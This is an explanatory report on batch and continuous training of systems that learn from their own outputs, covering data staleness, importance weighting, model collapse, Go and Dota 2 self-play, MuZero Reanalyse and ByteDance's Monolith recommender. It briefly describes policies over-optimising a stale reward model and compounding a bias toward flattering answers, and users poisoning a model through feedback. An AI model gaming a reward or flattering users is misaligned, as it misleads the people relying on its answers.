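# Continuous and batch training of AI systems that learn from their own outputs

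## How the two pipelines work and what goes out of date

Most machine learning starts from data that people wrote, photographed or labelled before the system existed. Some systems also learn from data that their own behaviour produced. A Go program plays against copies of itself and trains on the games. A coding assistant offers a completion, the programmer accepts or ignores it, and developers use that response in the next round of training. Every such system runs in a loop in which the model acts, its developers record and score what it did, training changes the model, and the changed model produces the next round of data.

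Developers can run this loop in two ways. In a batch pipeline, they collect data with a fixed version of the model, train on the data, test the result, deploy it and start again. In a continuous pipeline, data collection and updates run side by side, so new versions appear without separate rounds. Either way, parts of the system go out of date. Data come from a version that training has since replaced, and scores are based on answers the model no longer gives. Developers usually call this lag staleness and measure it in versions or hours.

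### One assistant on two schedules

In a chat assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, the model that writes the answers is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) define a policy as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the current state and everything that came before. For the assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next answer.

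In the batch pipeline, version 7 of the assistant answers users for a week while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. On Sunday the team closes the log of prompts, answers and ratings. Training needs far more scored answers than users rate, so the team first fits a reward model, which uses the log to predict how people would rate an answer. The policy, the model being trained, then writes new answers to the logged prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards the kinds of answer that score well. Each complete attempt used in training is called a rollout, which is one answer for the assistant but may be hours of work for a coding agent. From time to time the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights. The most promising checkpoint goes through a set of tests called a release gate. If it passes, it replaces version 7 as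 version 8, and a new log begins.

Samuel Denton leads platform research at Applied Compute, a company that trains agents for business customers. His *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (2026) describes the continuous cycle in four steps: serve a request and record the rollout, derive a learning signal from it, update the model, and serve the next request with the updated model. An assistant that learns from ratings can't follow this cycle exactly, because a user may rate an answer two hours after reading it, when the model may be several versions newer. The servers also keep answering other users with the old checkpoint until the new one arrives. Continuous training therefore reduces the lag but does not eliminate it.

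Many schedules lie between the two. Denton describes a range from a one-time batch through a daily batch to a "unified engine" that trains and serves together. He places many of today's enterprises at the one-time end because they have stored records but no live loop. The big chat assistants are close to that end too. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, explains that developers train them on feedback in big chunks before release and then freeze the weights, so telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change it. Weekly or daily rounds follow the same pattern at shorter intervals. The code-completion tool Cursor Tab has a new cycle every hour and a half to two hours. At the other end of the range, the weights change after every batch of rollouts.

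A single system can also run on two schedules at once. Gazi and colleagues describe a deployed algorithm that keeps learning while analysts study the data it gathered up to a cutoff date. The analysts' findings shape the next redeployment, and data gathered after the cutoff are left for the following round of analysis.

A short interval between updates leaves less data for judging each new version. Suppose the assistant collects 10,000 ratings a day, or about 420 an hour and 70,000 a week. The standard error on the share of approving ratings is then about 2.4 percentage points after an hour and 0.2 after a week. A one-point drop in approval would show in a weekly comparison but be lost in the noise of an hourly one. Frequent updates also create a security risk. According to Transformer, if a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily push it into racism, and with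 enough updates even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

### Three parts with separate clocks

So far the team has updated the policy and the reward model together, once a week, but it can update them on different schedules. It could refit the reward model every night and retrain the policy once a month, or update the policy every hour against a reward model from last spring.

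The third part, the strategy layer, is everything outside both sets of weights that steers the policy. It includes the standing instructions in the prompt, written procedures ("skills") for particular tasks, stored memories, and search settings. Transformer explains that when a chatbot appears to remember a user, the product has stored notes in a separate database, which the model consults like an attached file. Changing a note takes seconds and needs no training. An assistant's behavior can therefore change from one day to the next while its weights stay frozen, so calling a system "continuously updated" is not very informative without specifying which part changes.

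### Four kinds of staleness

The rollouts can be out of date. If the team trains version 8 directly on the ratings in the log, version 8 learns from answers that version 7 wrote. After a few hundred updates, the policy may rarely produce such answers.

The reward model can go out of date. In the weekly cycle above, the policy generates new answers during training, so the rollouts are fresh, but the reward model that scores them was trained on ratings of version 7's answers. The further the policy moves from version 7, the more the reward model has to extrapolate. Training too long against these scores leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

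The strategy layer can go out of date when the model is updated. Suppose version 7 often got dates wrong, so someone wrote a skill instructing it to check every date with a web search. If version 8 handles dates well, the skill only slows the assistant down until somebody removes it. A new version can also interpret an old instruction differently from its predecessor.

Finally, the deployed model can be out of date although every part matched on the day of release, because the world has moved. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement learning should never stop learning, name four sources of such change:

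1. Action-induced non-stationarity: the system's own actions alter what it meets later. A recommender that keeps suggesting one sort of content changes its users' tastes.
2. Changes in environment dynamics: things shift for reasons outside the system's control, such as seasons, ageing hardware, markets or regulation.
3. Evolving goals: the people in charge want something else. New safety rules or business priorities change the reward while the surroundings stay the same.
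4. Emergent novelty: situations turn up that no finite training phase contained, including rare and very costly ones.

For the assistant, these might be users who have learned to phrase questions in ways that get better answers, a new tax year, a company decision to shorten answers, and a programming library released last week.

Behdin and colleagues call the usual practice "train-then-fix". Performance declines after release until it falls below a human-set threshold, the team retrains the system, and the cycle repeats, so performance over time follows a sawtooth pattern. A system that keeps learning could in principle avoid these declines. In a small simulation in their appendix, a pendulum's joint slowly rusts, and the frozen policy fails as friction builds up while the continual learner keeps its performance. Their claim is limited to what they call measurable deployment, where the surroundings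 are too complex for the system to master and a trustworthy reward keeps arriving after release. It excludes cases like checkers, where a program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn.

One objection is that periodic retraining already counts as adaptation. Behdin and colleagues largely agree, but say the difference is whether an engineer or the system decides when and how to update. A second objection is that a fixed policy is safer because people can test it exhaustively and list its failures before anyone uses it. They reply that conditions change after testing, so the policy must either degrade or wait for human intervention, and both carry risks. This shows that every release must eventually be replaced, but not that the replacement must be continuous. A weekly cycle with a release gate would address the same concern. The condition that the reward be trustworthy is also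 hard for the assistant to meet, because its ratings come only from users who choose to leave them.

### The policy gradient and the importance ratio

Old rollouts do their damage through the training method, and the standard method is the policy gradient. In plain words: let the policy answer, score the answer, and adjust the weights so that well-scored answers become more probable. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives answer a to prompt s, and R(s, a) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the average reward over answers that the policy itself gives. The direction in which to move the weights is the average, over those same answers, of

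R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s),

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change of weights that raises the log-probability of answer a fastest.

The logarithm brings in the assumption that data are fresh. Without it, common answers would get pushed up more than rare ones just because they come up more often. The gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of π(a | s) divided by π(a | s), and this division exactly cancels the frequency with which the policy produces that answer. Another version of the policy produces answers with different frequencies, so the cancellation fails on its data. Data from the version being trained are called on-policy, and data from any other version are called off-policy. Behdin and colleagues say that interaction data become stale for an accurate gradient once the weights change. Cursor Tab's cycle is short for this reason as much as from any need to keep up with changes in the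 world.

There is a correction. Multiply each old rollout's contribution by the importance ratio, the probability of the answer under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose that users ask one question over and over and the assistant knows two answers to it, a long one and a short one. Version 7 gave the long answer 80% of the time, and the policy now in training gives it 50% of the time. Users approve of 40% of the long answers and 90% of the short ones. The log holds 100 answers:

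| Answer | In the log | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 40% |
| Short | 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 90% |

Without weighting, the approval rate in the log is 50% (32 approvals of long answers plus 18 of short ones). The new policy's true rate is 65%, halfway between 40% and 90%. Weighting by the ratios makes the 32 approvals count as 20 and the 18 count as 45, for a total of 65 out of 100, and the same weights correct the gradient.

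Reweighting becomes less reliable as the two versions drift apart. If version 7 had given the short answer only twice in 100 times, each of those two ratings would carry a weight of 25, and the whole estimate would depend on two users. If version 7 had never given it, there would be no ratings to reweight. The problem is worse for long answers, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a language model writes one at a time). If two versions' probabilities differ by 2% on each token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 200-token answer differ by a factor of about 52. Some systems therefore also limit how many versions behind a rollout can be.

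The ratio also corrects only for which model wrote the answers. The 90% in the table still comes from last week's users, and if the reward model is out of date or the world has changed, the weighted sum estimates the wrong quantity, even if it does so precisely.

Methods other than the policy gradient can make better use of old rollouts. Denton reports an experiment that used distillation, in which a better-informed teacher model guides a student token by token, to make a coding agent submit its work before its fortieth turn. The old rollouts contained practically no examples of the agent doing so. Even so, training on them, with hints to the teacher about the approaching deadline, raised the submission rate from about 22% to 60%, while the share of tasks whose tests passed stayed about the same. Letting the current model write one fresh step from each old rollout improved the combined result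 further, by an amount he does not give. These are a vendor's own figures on one narrow habit, but they suggest that old rollouts are a bigger problem for some methods than for others.

### Three ways back into the training data

A system's outputs can enter its later training as scored attempts, through their influence on the people and sources that supply new data, or as text to imitate. Each route causes different problems.

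When attempts are scored, training can push the policy away from poor answers as well as towards good ones, so a mistake does not automatically reproduce itself. The danger is that errors in the scores can compound. If the reward model scores flattering answers slightly too high, the policy learns to produce more of them, they fill the next log, and each further round of training reinforces the bias.

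A model can also affect its later training data through people and places, without its outputs being copied. For example, users who dislike long answers may stop using the assistant, so the next month's ratings come from those who like them. The logged ratings then improve even though the assistant is no better. The importance ratio doesn't correct for this, because it reweights answers and the change is in who rates them. Researchers study such effects under the name "performative prediction".

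Plain imitation has the best-developed theory. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the name "model collapse" to the degeneration that occurs when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often has much less variety.

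The simplest example uses a Gaussian, the bell curve, which is defined by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose we draw n numbers from a real Gaussian, fit a curve to them, replace them with n new numbers drawn from the fitted curve, and repeat. The ordinary fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, which always lies at least as close to the sample as the true mean does. The estimated variance is therefore too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*). After t generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t of the original. With n = 100, that leaves 99% after one generation, about 61% after 50 and about 13% after 200, even though every fit was done correctly.

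Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, but the variance still goes to zero with probability one, as the theorem by Shumailov and colleagues shows for this unbiased version. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) points out that the expected variance then stays constant, while the expected standard deviation (the square root of the variance) still shrinks by a fixed factor each generation. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but the product of many such factors usually shrinks. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99%. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant while nearly all the others shrink. For n = 100, a typical run has about 60% of its variance left after 50 generations, even though the average over all runs is still 100%.

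How fast this happens depends on how much data each generation gets. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations before the Gaussian's spread vanishes grows roughly in proportion to n. They also studied a crude language model that stores only the frequency of each word. Their bounds imply that a word that occurred 100 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that occurred once in a large text, the chance is between 1% and 3%.

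### Replacing old data or adding to it

In all of these calculations, the old data is discarded. Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained first on Wikipedia text and then on its own continuations of that text. Later generations predicted real Wikipedia text noticeably worse when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of it at every generation.

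Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training data with adding to it. They trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Error on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them. Because adding stories also makes the collection larger, they ran a control in which purely synthetic data replaced the old data but grew to the same size as the accumulated collection. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

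An analysis of simple linear models suggests why error grows more when each generation's data replace the old data than when they are added to it. Under replacement, every generation adds its full share of noise, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the data of generation i make up only about 1/i of the pool, and their noise adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded. Even so, in an experiment with generated images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

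For the Gaussian, Turgeman and Tirer prove that under accumulation the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original, where n is the size of the first, real sample. With n = 100, that floor is 98%, even if all later data are synthetic. Recovering the true curve also requires new real data. Any fixed share is enough in the long run, and nobody has to tell real data from generated data. But once more than half of each new batch is generated, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly, and the slowdown grows without limit as the share of real data approaches zero. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2026), reaches a matching result, that collapse occurs unless the data are retained or grow fast enough.

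*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the question to networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train only on synthetic data without collapsing if everything it learns from traces back to stable sources, but one unstable source upstream is enough to make it collapse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) respond to the alarm over model collapse in *Position*, arguing that researchers often mean different things by the term. They count eight definitions in 28 papers. They consider it unrealistic to assume that new data replaces all earlier data, since older web text remains available after a model is trained. They expect no catastrophic decline in models trained on web text. They expect some rare cases to disappear, but say that nobody knows how many or how fast.

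That argument seems right for training on the web, but it applies less well to the assistant with the rating buttons. A team that trains each week only on last week's log, then deletes it, is replacing its data in the strict sense. Whether the team is at risk of collapse depends on what it keeps.

Which data a team should keep depends on how it trains its model. For imitation, it is safest to keep old answers, especially text that people wrote. Policy gradient training needs rollouts from the current version of the model, or at least older rollouts with the recorded probabilities needed to compute the importance ratio. A team that uses both methods on the same log needs two rules for how long to keep the data.

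## Self-play in Go and Dota 2

Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves train without feedback from users or raters, because the rules of the game determine who won. This makes the effect of the training schedule easier to see.

### AlphaGo Zero's evaluation match

AlphaGo Zero learned the two-player board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its developer, DeepMind (2017), reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

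A single neural network guides the program. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before moving, the program also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores 1,600 possible continuations, steered by the network, and counts how often it tries each move. These counts give a new set of move probabilities, π, and the program chooses its move from them. At the end of the game the rules supply the result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

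(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared part pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, and the logarithm pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with three processes:

1. Self-play: the best player so far plays 25,000 games against itself in each round.
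2. Training: the optimiser draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
3. Evaluation: the checkpoint plays 400 games against the best player. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the generation of games and becomes the player to beat.

The three processes ran in parallel, so training continued during matches. The optimiser ran continuously, while the player that produced the data was updated in batch fashion, changing only when a new version passed the release gate.

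The 55% threshold was meant to avoid promoting a checkpoint that had just been lucky. In 400 games between equal players, the number of wins has a standard deviation of 10, so an equal checkpoint would win more than 220 games only about 2% of the time. The threshold also rejects most small improvements. A checkpoint that truly wins 52% of its games passes about one time in ten. This does little harm, because training continues and another candidate arrives 1,000 steps later. The three-day run had 700,000 steps and 4.9 million self-play games, so even a full match for every checkpoint would have added only about 6% more games.

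The stated purpose of AlphaGo Zero's gate was to keep the quality of the training games high. Unlike release gates on live products, the gate didn't protect users from a bad version, because AlphaGo Zero had no users.

Many of those games were still old. Half a million games is 20 rounds, or about seven hours of play at the run's average pace, and several earlier players may have contributed to them. The games' age matters less here than it would for a policy gradient, because the network learns to imitate the search, and the search's output for a position remains usable whichever player reached that position. Output from a search that used an older network is weaker than it could be, but training on it does not require an importance ratio.

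AlphaGo Zero was also trained to imitate its own output, with older games discarded, and simple models collapse under these conditions. It improved anyway, because the search found better moves than the network did alone. In a later, 40-day run, the bare network had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the same network with search had a rating of 5,185. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. The rules of Go also determined the result of every game, independently of the network's evaluation. The team kept the games varied by adding random noise to the search and by choosing each of the first 30 moves with probability proportional to its visit count in the search, instead of always playing the most-visited move. Silver and colleagues saw smooth progress, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect.

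The search settings, which are this system's strategy layer, changed much less often. The team tuned them before the three-day run using a network from a preliminary run, and again for the 40-day run using the network that the three-day run had produced.

### AlphaZero drops the match

In December 2017 DeepMind generalised the program to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero dropped the evaluation match and the selection of a best player. AlphaZero has one network, which training updates continually, and self-play always uses the latest weights. Training and self-play need to exchange very little. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a design in which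 training passes its newest network to self-play through shared storage, and self-play passes back finished games.

AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. A year later, the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported that AlphaZero won 61% of games. Much else had changed between the two systems besides the move to continuous training, so AlphaZero's advantage may not be due to that move. The AlphaZero column below uses figures from the 2017 preprint.

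| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the games | Best player so far | Latest network |
| Release gate | More than 55% of 400 games | None |
| Search per move in training | 1,600 simulations | 800 simulations |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Rotated and reflected boards | Yes, eight versions of each position | No |
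| Settings | Tuned for Go | Mostly shared by three games |

AlphaZero trained on over four times as many games as AlphaGo Zero and used twice as many positions per training step. But it did not use board symmetry to generate extra data, had no Go-specific tuning, and did half as much search per move. Its reported training time also differs, from 34 hours in the preprint to 13 days in the journal paper. A controlled test would train one program twice, with and without the match between the new network and the current best, and change nothing else.

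The result shows that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without a release gate. The journal version also reports that independent training runs reached similar strength. This is more useful evidence, because if ungated updates often did lasting harm to training, some of those runs should have ended up much weaker.

Later open versions of these programs show how much the other choices matter. KataGo builds on AlphaZero's process and architecture but was designed to learn without huge computing resources. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a fifty-fold reduction in computation over comparable methods. KataGo overtook the final model of ELF OpenGo, an earlier replication, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), whereas ELF had needed thousands for two weeks. Part of the gain comes from extra training targets, such as predicting the opponent's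 next move and which player will own each point of the board. Because efficiency differs so much between programs of the same family, comparing one program with another won't show what a release gate contributes.

### OpenAI Five and data a few minutes old

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from each hero. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play it from June 2018 to April 2019, when the system beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training in unusual detail.

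OpenAI Five has no tree search. It learned by proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, so the age of its data directly affected training. At first, each rollout worker played a whole game with one set of weights and then sent the data to the optimiser. A training game could take up to two hours because the team ran the games at half speed to run more of them at once. By the time the data arrived, they could be thousands of gradient steps out of date, and the gradients computed from them were "often useless or destructive".

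The team then split the games into segments, with each worker sending its data after every 256 decisions, about 34 seconds of game time, while the game continues. The optimiser samples from a buffer of recent data and publishes new weights every 32 gradient steps. The machines that choose the heroes' actions fetch the new weights about once a minute and continue the same game, so about a hundred versions of the policy can play parts of a two-hour game. Language-model systems that generate and train at the same time have the same problem with long answers.

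To find out how fresh the data had to be, the team measured staleness and sample reuse. If version N of the policy produced a sample and the optimiser is working on version M, the sample's staleness is M − N. Sample reuse is the rate at which the optimiser consumes samples divided by the rate at which the workers produce them, so a value of 2 means that the optimiser uses each sample twice on average.

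Berner and colleagues tested the effect of staleness by putting a queue between the workers and the optimiser to delay the data, then counting how many more versions the system needed to reach a given skill. A delay of about eight versions, which is 256 gradient steps or a few minutes in a run that lasted months, slowed training significantly. They had expected their small learning rate to make such a delay unimportant. The final system aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1.

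To test the effect of reusing samples in Dota 2, OpenAI cut the number of rollout workers and left the optimiser unchanged. Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With one-eighth of the workers, measured reuse rose to about 6.3 and the policy stalled below a skill rating of 75, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the finished system scored above 250. Producing more data than the optimiser could use helped slightly, because the optimiser samples at random. When each sample is used once on average, about 26% of samples are used more than once and about 37% are never used.

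These experiments covered only roughly the first week of training, at an eighth of the batch size of a later full run, and the team lacked the resources to repeat each setting. In the reuse experiment, having fewer workers also reduced the variety of games, so some of the damage attributed to reuse may come from that loss of variety.

To avoid stale data entirely, the team also tried a synchronous run that waited for fresh samples and used none more than once. Per update, it learned about as well as the normal asynchronous run, whose data lagged by about one version. But the asynchronous run reached a rating of 150 nearly three times as fast in wall-clock time because it didn't have to wait.

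AlphaGo Zero learned well from a pool of old games spanning about seven hours, using each position about twice, assuming roughly 150 moves per game. OpenAI Five, by contrast, learned more slowly when its data were only minutes old. The most likely explanation is that AlphaGo Zero was trained to imitate search results while OpenAI Five was trained with a policy gradient, but the systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

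### Surgery on a running system

The game and the network also kept changing during the ten months of training, a problem that fresh data did not solve. Valve, the company behind Dota 2, released new versions with different items, maps and rules, and the OpenAI team added inputs, actions and heroes. Starting again after every change would have been too expensive, so the team developed a set of tools, which it called "surgery", to turn the old network into a new one that played equally well and then continue training.

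The new network must give every action the same probability as before. Suppose a layer computes y = W₁x + b₁, the next layer computes z = W₂y + b₂, and the team wants more units in y. It adds random rows to W₁ and b₁, and columns of zeros to W₂. The zeros keep the new units from affecting z, so the network behaves as it did before. Later training can change the zeros if the new units prove useful. The team can add a new input, such as a timer for an event in the game, in the same way, by starting the weights on that input at zero.

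The trick doesn't work for the network's memory, a recurrent layer that takes its own outputs as inputs. When the team doubled this layer to 4,096 units in August 2018, they used small random weights, as large as they could make them without a noticeable loss of skill. Random weights of normal size would have disrupted play, and zeros would have left the new units permanently identical to one another. The whole network grew from about 44 million to 157 million parameters.

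Changes to the game itself needed a different approach. When a new version of Dota 2 came out, the team could usually just install it on the rollout machines and let the policy adapt. Where possible, they introduced a change in a few games and raised the share to 100%. If skill fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly. They learned to do this from "buyback", an action that returns a dead hero to the game for a price. The team switched control of buyback from a hand-written script to the network all at once, and the network was worse at it. The policy then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. In this report's terms, the change moved part of the strategy layer into the weights, and the rest of the policy needed time to adjust.

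Over ten months the team completed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks. The last major one moved the system to a new game version eight days before the match with OG.

To check how much time and computation surgery had saved, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final game version and network architecture. Rerun took two months and about 20% of the computation of the original run, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when training stopped, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level, so the many changes during the original run probably did some lasting damage.

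A team member found one sign of such damage by accident. Surgery could not easily remove parts of the network, so obsolete parts stayed in place. Setting 128 parameters left over from an abandoned experiment to zero made the system win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version, though nobody could explain why zero was special.

Still, Rerun was not a fair alternative to surgery, because it depended on an environment, a network and training settings that the team had worked out during the original run. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they admit that in practice they would have made fewer changes. They see little need for surgery when the environment is known from the start.

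Training from scratch also caused a problem that the original run had avoided. Rerun's policy could use the Divine Rapier from the beginning. This item drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. The agents' skill declined as they began to use it, and rose again only when the team repeated the experiment with the item banned. In the original run, the item became available months into training, after the team had switched the heroes from individual rewards to fully shared ones. The team suspects that this order protected the original run, because an item that changes hands makes individual rewards less predictable.

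### Searching old positions again

OpenAI Five dealt with staleness by moving data faster. A program with tree search can instead update old data. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of its environment and searches with that model, so it can play both Atari video games and board games. Producing games with this search takes a lot of computation, so *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) includes a variant, Reanalyse, that gets more use out of each game.

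Suppose MuZero played a position last week and its search gave 60% of the visits to move A. Reanalyse takes the position out of storage and runs the search again with the newest weights. With the better network, the search finds a flaw in move A and gives most of the visits to move B. MuZero then trains on the new visit counts without having to play another game. Stored data are not "frozen labels", as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, because Reanalyse can update their training targets.

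The estimate of the position's value needs refreshing too. For a position at time t, the target is

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿv,

where u₁ to uₙ are the rewards recorded over the next n steps of the old game, γ is a discount on later rewards, and v is a recent network's estimate of the position reached after those n steps. The rewards are facts and stay as they were. Only v changes. Reanalyse also shortened n from 10 to 5, which makes the target depend less on how the older policy went on to play.

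In this variant, fresh searches supplied the move targets for 80% of updates, and training drew 2.0 samples from each stored state instead of 0.1. The team also reduced the weight of the value target to a quarter, partly to avoid overfitting, so refreshing the targets does not remove every risk of reusing data.

*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) makes this adjustable through the Reanalyse fraction, the share of training targets that come from reanalysed data rather than new interaction. A team that can easily generate new games can keep the fraction low. If new games are difficult or impossible to generate, the team can raise the fraction until the system learns from stored data alone, a method known as MuZero Unplugged.

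Each new search in Reanalyse takes computation. The method updates the training targets for old positions but cannot change which positions are in storage. If the newest policy plays a different opening, it will reach positions that the old games do not contain, and it needs new games to learn about them. Reanalyse also requires a system that uses search, which OpenAI Five did not.

### A reward that never goes out of date

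All of these remedies rely on the reward staying correct. A Go game from the first hour of training still has the same winner on the last day, so nobody has to refit a reward model. The program's judgement of moves and positions does go out of date, but more computation can repair it. The rules also make testing easy, because the team can have two versions play each other as many times as it likes, whereas a team with a chat assistant has to wait for more user ratings.

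In Dota 2, the team rewarded OpenAI Five for winning and for events along the way, such as collecting resources, and found these extra rewards important for successful training. The team designed them once, at the start, from its own knowledge of the game, and made only minor adjustments when new versions came out. The combined reward was only a proxy for winning. When the team set those 128 leftover parameters to zero, the win rate rose but the combined reward hardly changed, which the team believes is why training had never found the improvement.

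In self-play, a program trains against itself and its earlier versions. Even an exact reward scores only the games the program plays, so a weakness that none of these opponents exploits can persist however long training continues. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions to keep its strategies from narrowing. When OpenAI opened it to the public, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams still found ways to beat it. KataGo had a perfectly reliable reward, and its latest networks had over 15,000 GPU-days of training, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that opponents trained to exploit KataGo could defeat it.

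## Recommendation and ride matching at ByteDance and Lyft

Unlike the rules of Go, the interests of a video app's users change from one hour to the next, and new videos arrive all the time, so a recommender goes out of date even if it was accurate at release. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to keep training while it serves users.

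### How Monolith turns clicks into updates

A recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or buy each item it could show. Monolith makes these predictions with two kinds of parameters, embeddings and dense layers. An embedding is a list of numbers that stores what the model has learned about one ID, such as a user's or a video's. The dense layers are an ordinary neural network, shared by all users and items, that turns the embeddings into a prediction.

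Training starts with a batch stage, in which the model goes through historical data once. After release, the model enters an online stage and trains on user actions as they come in. ByteDance returns to the batch stage when it changes the model's architecture and has to retrain.

Each training example needs two things: the features the model had when it made a recommendation, and what the user then did. They arrive separately and in no reliable order, so Monolith has to join them:

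1. When the model makes a recommendation, the system writes the features to a queue under a key that is unique to that request.
2. When the user acts, the system writes the action to a second queue under the same key.
3. A program called the online joiner uses the key to find the matching features and combines them with the action into a training example.
4. The training machines read the example and update the parameters.

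The joiner looks for the features in memory first and then on disk. It uses the disk because a user may buy an item days after seeing it, and memory could not hold the features of every recommendation that users have yet to act on. So a click can affect the model within minutes, but a purchase may not affect it until days later, however often ByteDance updates the model.

The features must also date from the moment of the recommendation. If the joiner attached today's viewing history to last week's recommendation, the model would learn from information it did not have at the time. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a more recent recommender that avoids this by reconstructing each user's history as it stood at the time of the request.

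Most recommendations get no response, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored ones. This makes clicks look more common in the training data than they really are, so the system has to correct its predictions. Suppose users click on 1% of recommendations and the system keeps every click but only a tenth of the non-clicks. The number of non-clicks per click falls from 99 to 9.9, so the model learns a click rate of about 9.2%. Multiplying the predicted odds by one tenth brings the prediction back to 1%. Monolith makes this correction when it serves users, by adjusting the logarithm of the odds.

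### Two copies of the parameters

Monolith keeps one copy of a model's parameters on its training servers and another on the servers that handle user requests. A model usually takes up several terabytes, so copying all of it at once would strain the network and need twice the memory. The servers also have to keep handling requests during the transfer.

ByteDance therefore copies only the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer, every few minutes or less. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute and each contains 1,024 numbers, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. ByteDance copies the dense layers once a day, when traffic is lowest, for example at midnight. For most of the day, the live model combines embeddings that are minutes old with dense layers that are hours old.

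This mismatch is tolerable because the dense layers change slowly. Every training example contributes to them, so another hour of data makes little difference. But a video uploaded this morning may have only a few hundred views, and the next few hundred can change its embedding a great deal. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious harm from the older dense layers, though they don't report an experiment that isolates the effect. The arrangement could work less well after an event that changed all users' behaviour at once, since the dense layers would then have more to learn.

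Monolith's backups can lag too, because it saves a snapshot of its training servers only once a day. A server that fails loses up to a day of learning. Liu and colleagues estimate the loss for 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on any day, and 15 million daily users. On average, one server fails every ten days, and each failure loses a day of feedback from about 15,000 users. The team had expected to need more frequent snapshots, but saw almost no loss of quality with daily ones.

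### Testing the interval between updates

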